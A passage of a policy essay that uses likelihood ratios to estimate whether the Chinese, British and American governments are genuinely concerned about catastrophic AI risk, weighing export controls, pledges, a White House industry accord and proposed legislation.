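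The export controls are harder to judge. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft that covers 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* was already unsure whether talk of such restrictions came from worry about AI's behaviour or from fear of losing know-how. The ban on exporting malware generators is some evidence of concern about misuse. But the draft restricts exports, and a model that escaped human control inside China would be just as dangerous as one that escaped abroad.

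The last row gives the contrary evidence. Its ratios come from the earlier estimates for catastrophic-risk tests. The sympathetic reader assumes the tests would be expensive to add, and the sceptic assumes they would be cheap. Beijing has had opportunities to require more. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law without creating new legal requirements, and that a new standard on AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly.

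The table leaves out China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Roytburg says began with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes China's new institutions as part of a bid to set the rules. The Chinese government would want that influence whether or not it feared AI.

#### Multiplying the ratios

The sympathetic reader's ratios multiply to about 5.9:

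1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 0.84 ≈ 5.9

The sceptic's ratios multiply to about 0.52, because all of them are 1 except for 1.1, 1.1 and 0.43. If both readers start 30% confident that China is concerned, the sympathetic reader ends at 72% and the sceptic at 18%.

This treats the eight items as independent, which they aren't. The Bletchley signature, the company pledge, Xi's speech and Framework 3.0 all state the same official position, that AI should develop quickly but safely. If they all follow from one decision to state it, they should count as one item. Even if that item gets the highest of the four ratios, the sympathetic result is much lower. CnAISDA and Shanghai AI Lab also overlap, since the lab is a member of the association.

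| How the reader counts the evidence | Sympathetic product | Sympathetic confidence | Sceptical product | Sceptical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eight separate items** | 5.9 | 72% | 0.52 | 18% |
| **The four texts as one item** | 3.2 | 58% | 0.52 | 18% |
| **CnAISDA and the laboratory also as one item** | 2.5 | 51% | 0.52 | 18% |

The truth probably lies between the first and last rows, because each new text adds a little. The sceptic's result doesn't change, because the sceptic already gave the repeated items a ratio of 1.

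The two readers disagree most about the missing tests. If the sceptic accepted that the tests would be expensive to add, the sceptic's confidence would return to its starting value of 30%. If the sympathetic reader accepted that the tests would be cheap, the 58% in the second row would fall to 41%. The two readers would therefore learn more from finding out how much the tests would cost Chinese regulators than from arguing about another speech.

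### Britain

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham also plans to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

Burnham speaks for the government, so the signal is clearly the government's. But a British government that wasn't worried would also enjoy leading such talks, and the government gave up almost nothing by calling for them. There is no agreement yet to breach. The main evidence against the government being worried is that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, as Business Quarter reported. A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

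A concerned government could have good reason to wait. Britain has few leading developers apart from Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company, so British rules alone would do little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. International principles could do more. An unconcerned government could give the same explanation for doing nothing at home.

Suppose that 90% of concerned British governments would have made the call and 60% would have put off the bill, while 75% of unconcerned ones would have done each. The ratios are 1.2 for the call and 0.8 for the delay, which nearly cancel out. By the earlier estimate, the AI Security Institute's funding raises an observer's confidence that Britain is concerned from 30% to 40%. The call and the delay together lower it to about 39%.

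### The United States

American signals conflict because the people sending them disagree. On the day Xi visited the White House, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), although his Treasury secretary had just proposed the incident channel to China. Trump can overrule a Treasury secretary, so his words are better evidence about American policy.

Trump did put his name to one document on AI risk. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of several American companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. The Beijing News (2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

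- internal controls, including measures to stop models from breaking into computer systems
- a team to keep those controls working
- an independent outside reviewer
- an independent committee of the board

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and provides no penalties.

In the accord, as in China's 2024 pledge, a government endorses promises that companies will pay for and nobody will enforce. The accord is more demanding because it requires an outside reviewer and covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But a president who wanted to avoid regulation would also have found it useful, since it let him respond to public alarm about AI without asking Congress for a law. Trump's executive order of June 2026 has similar limits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as the beginning of a classified process for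 evaluating models, focused on cybersecurity, that "remains voluntary, contested, and incomplete".

The most drastic American proposal comes from outside the administration. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it has not become law. Introducing it showed that two legislators were worried, much as Zeng's signature showed that a Chinese scholar was. If Congress passed the bill and the government enforced it, American companies would lose enormous sums, which few governments would accept unless they were worried too.

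Illustrative ratios for the United States might be 0.78 for Trump's dismissals, as estimated earlier, 1.3 for the accord and 1.1 for the incident channel. They multiply to about 1.1, so an observer who was 30% confident that the United States is concerned would become only 32% confident.

### Would any of the three pass a strict test?

A strict test would require a single act by the government itself that even a sceptic would give a likelihood ratio of about 10. Two acts discussed earlier might qualify: blocking the release of a dangerous model and requiring checks on models that only their developers use.

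None of the three passes. China's new registration process might give officials a chance to stop a dangerous open release, but both results announced in October were approvals. American officials test some models before release, but outsiders don't know whether they have ever refused one. Britain's institute has no power to keep a model off the market, and the government has put off the bill that might have created such a power.

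Failing such a test is only weak evidence of indifference, as the earlier estimates for a blocked release showed. The evidence is even weaker if the government had no dangerous model to block.

The same act should also get different ratios in different countries. Britain could require checks on models used only inside companies without affecting many developers, so an unconcerned British government might pass such a law for the prestige. The same law would restrict far more companies in China or the United States, so passing it there would be much better evidence of concern.
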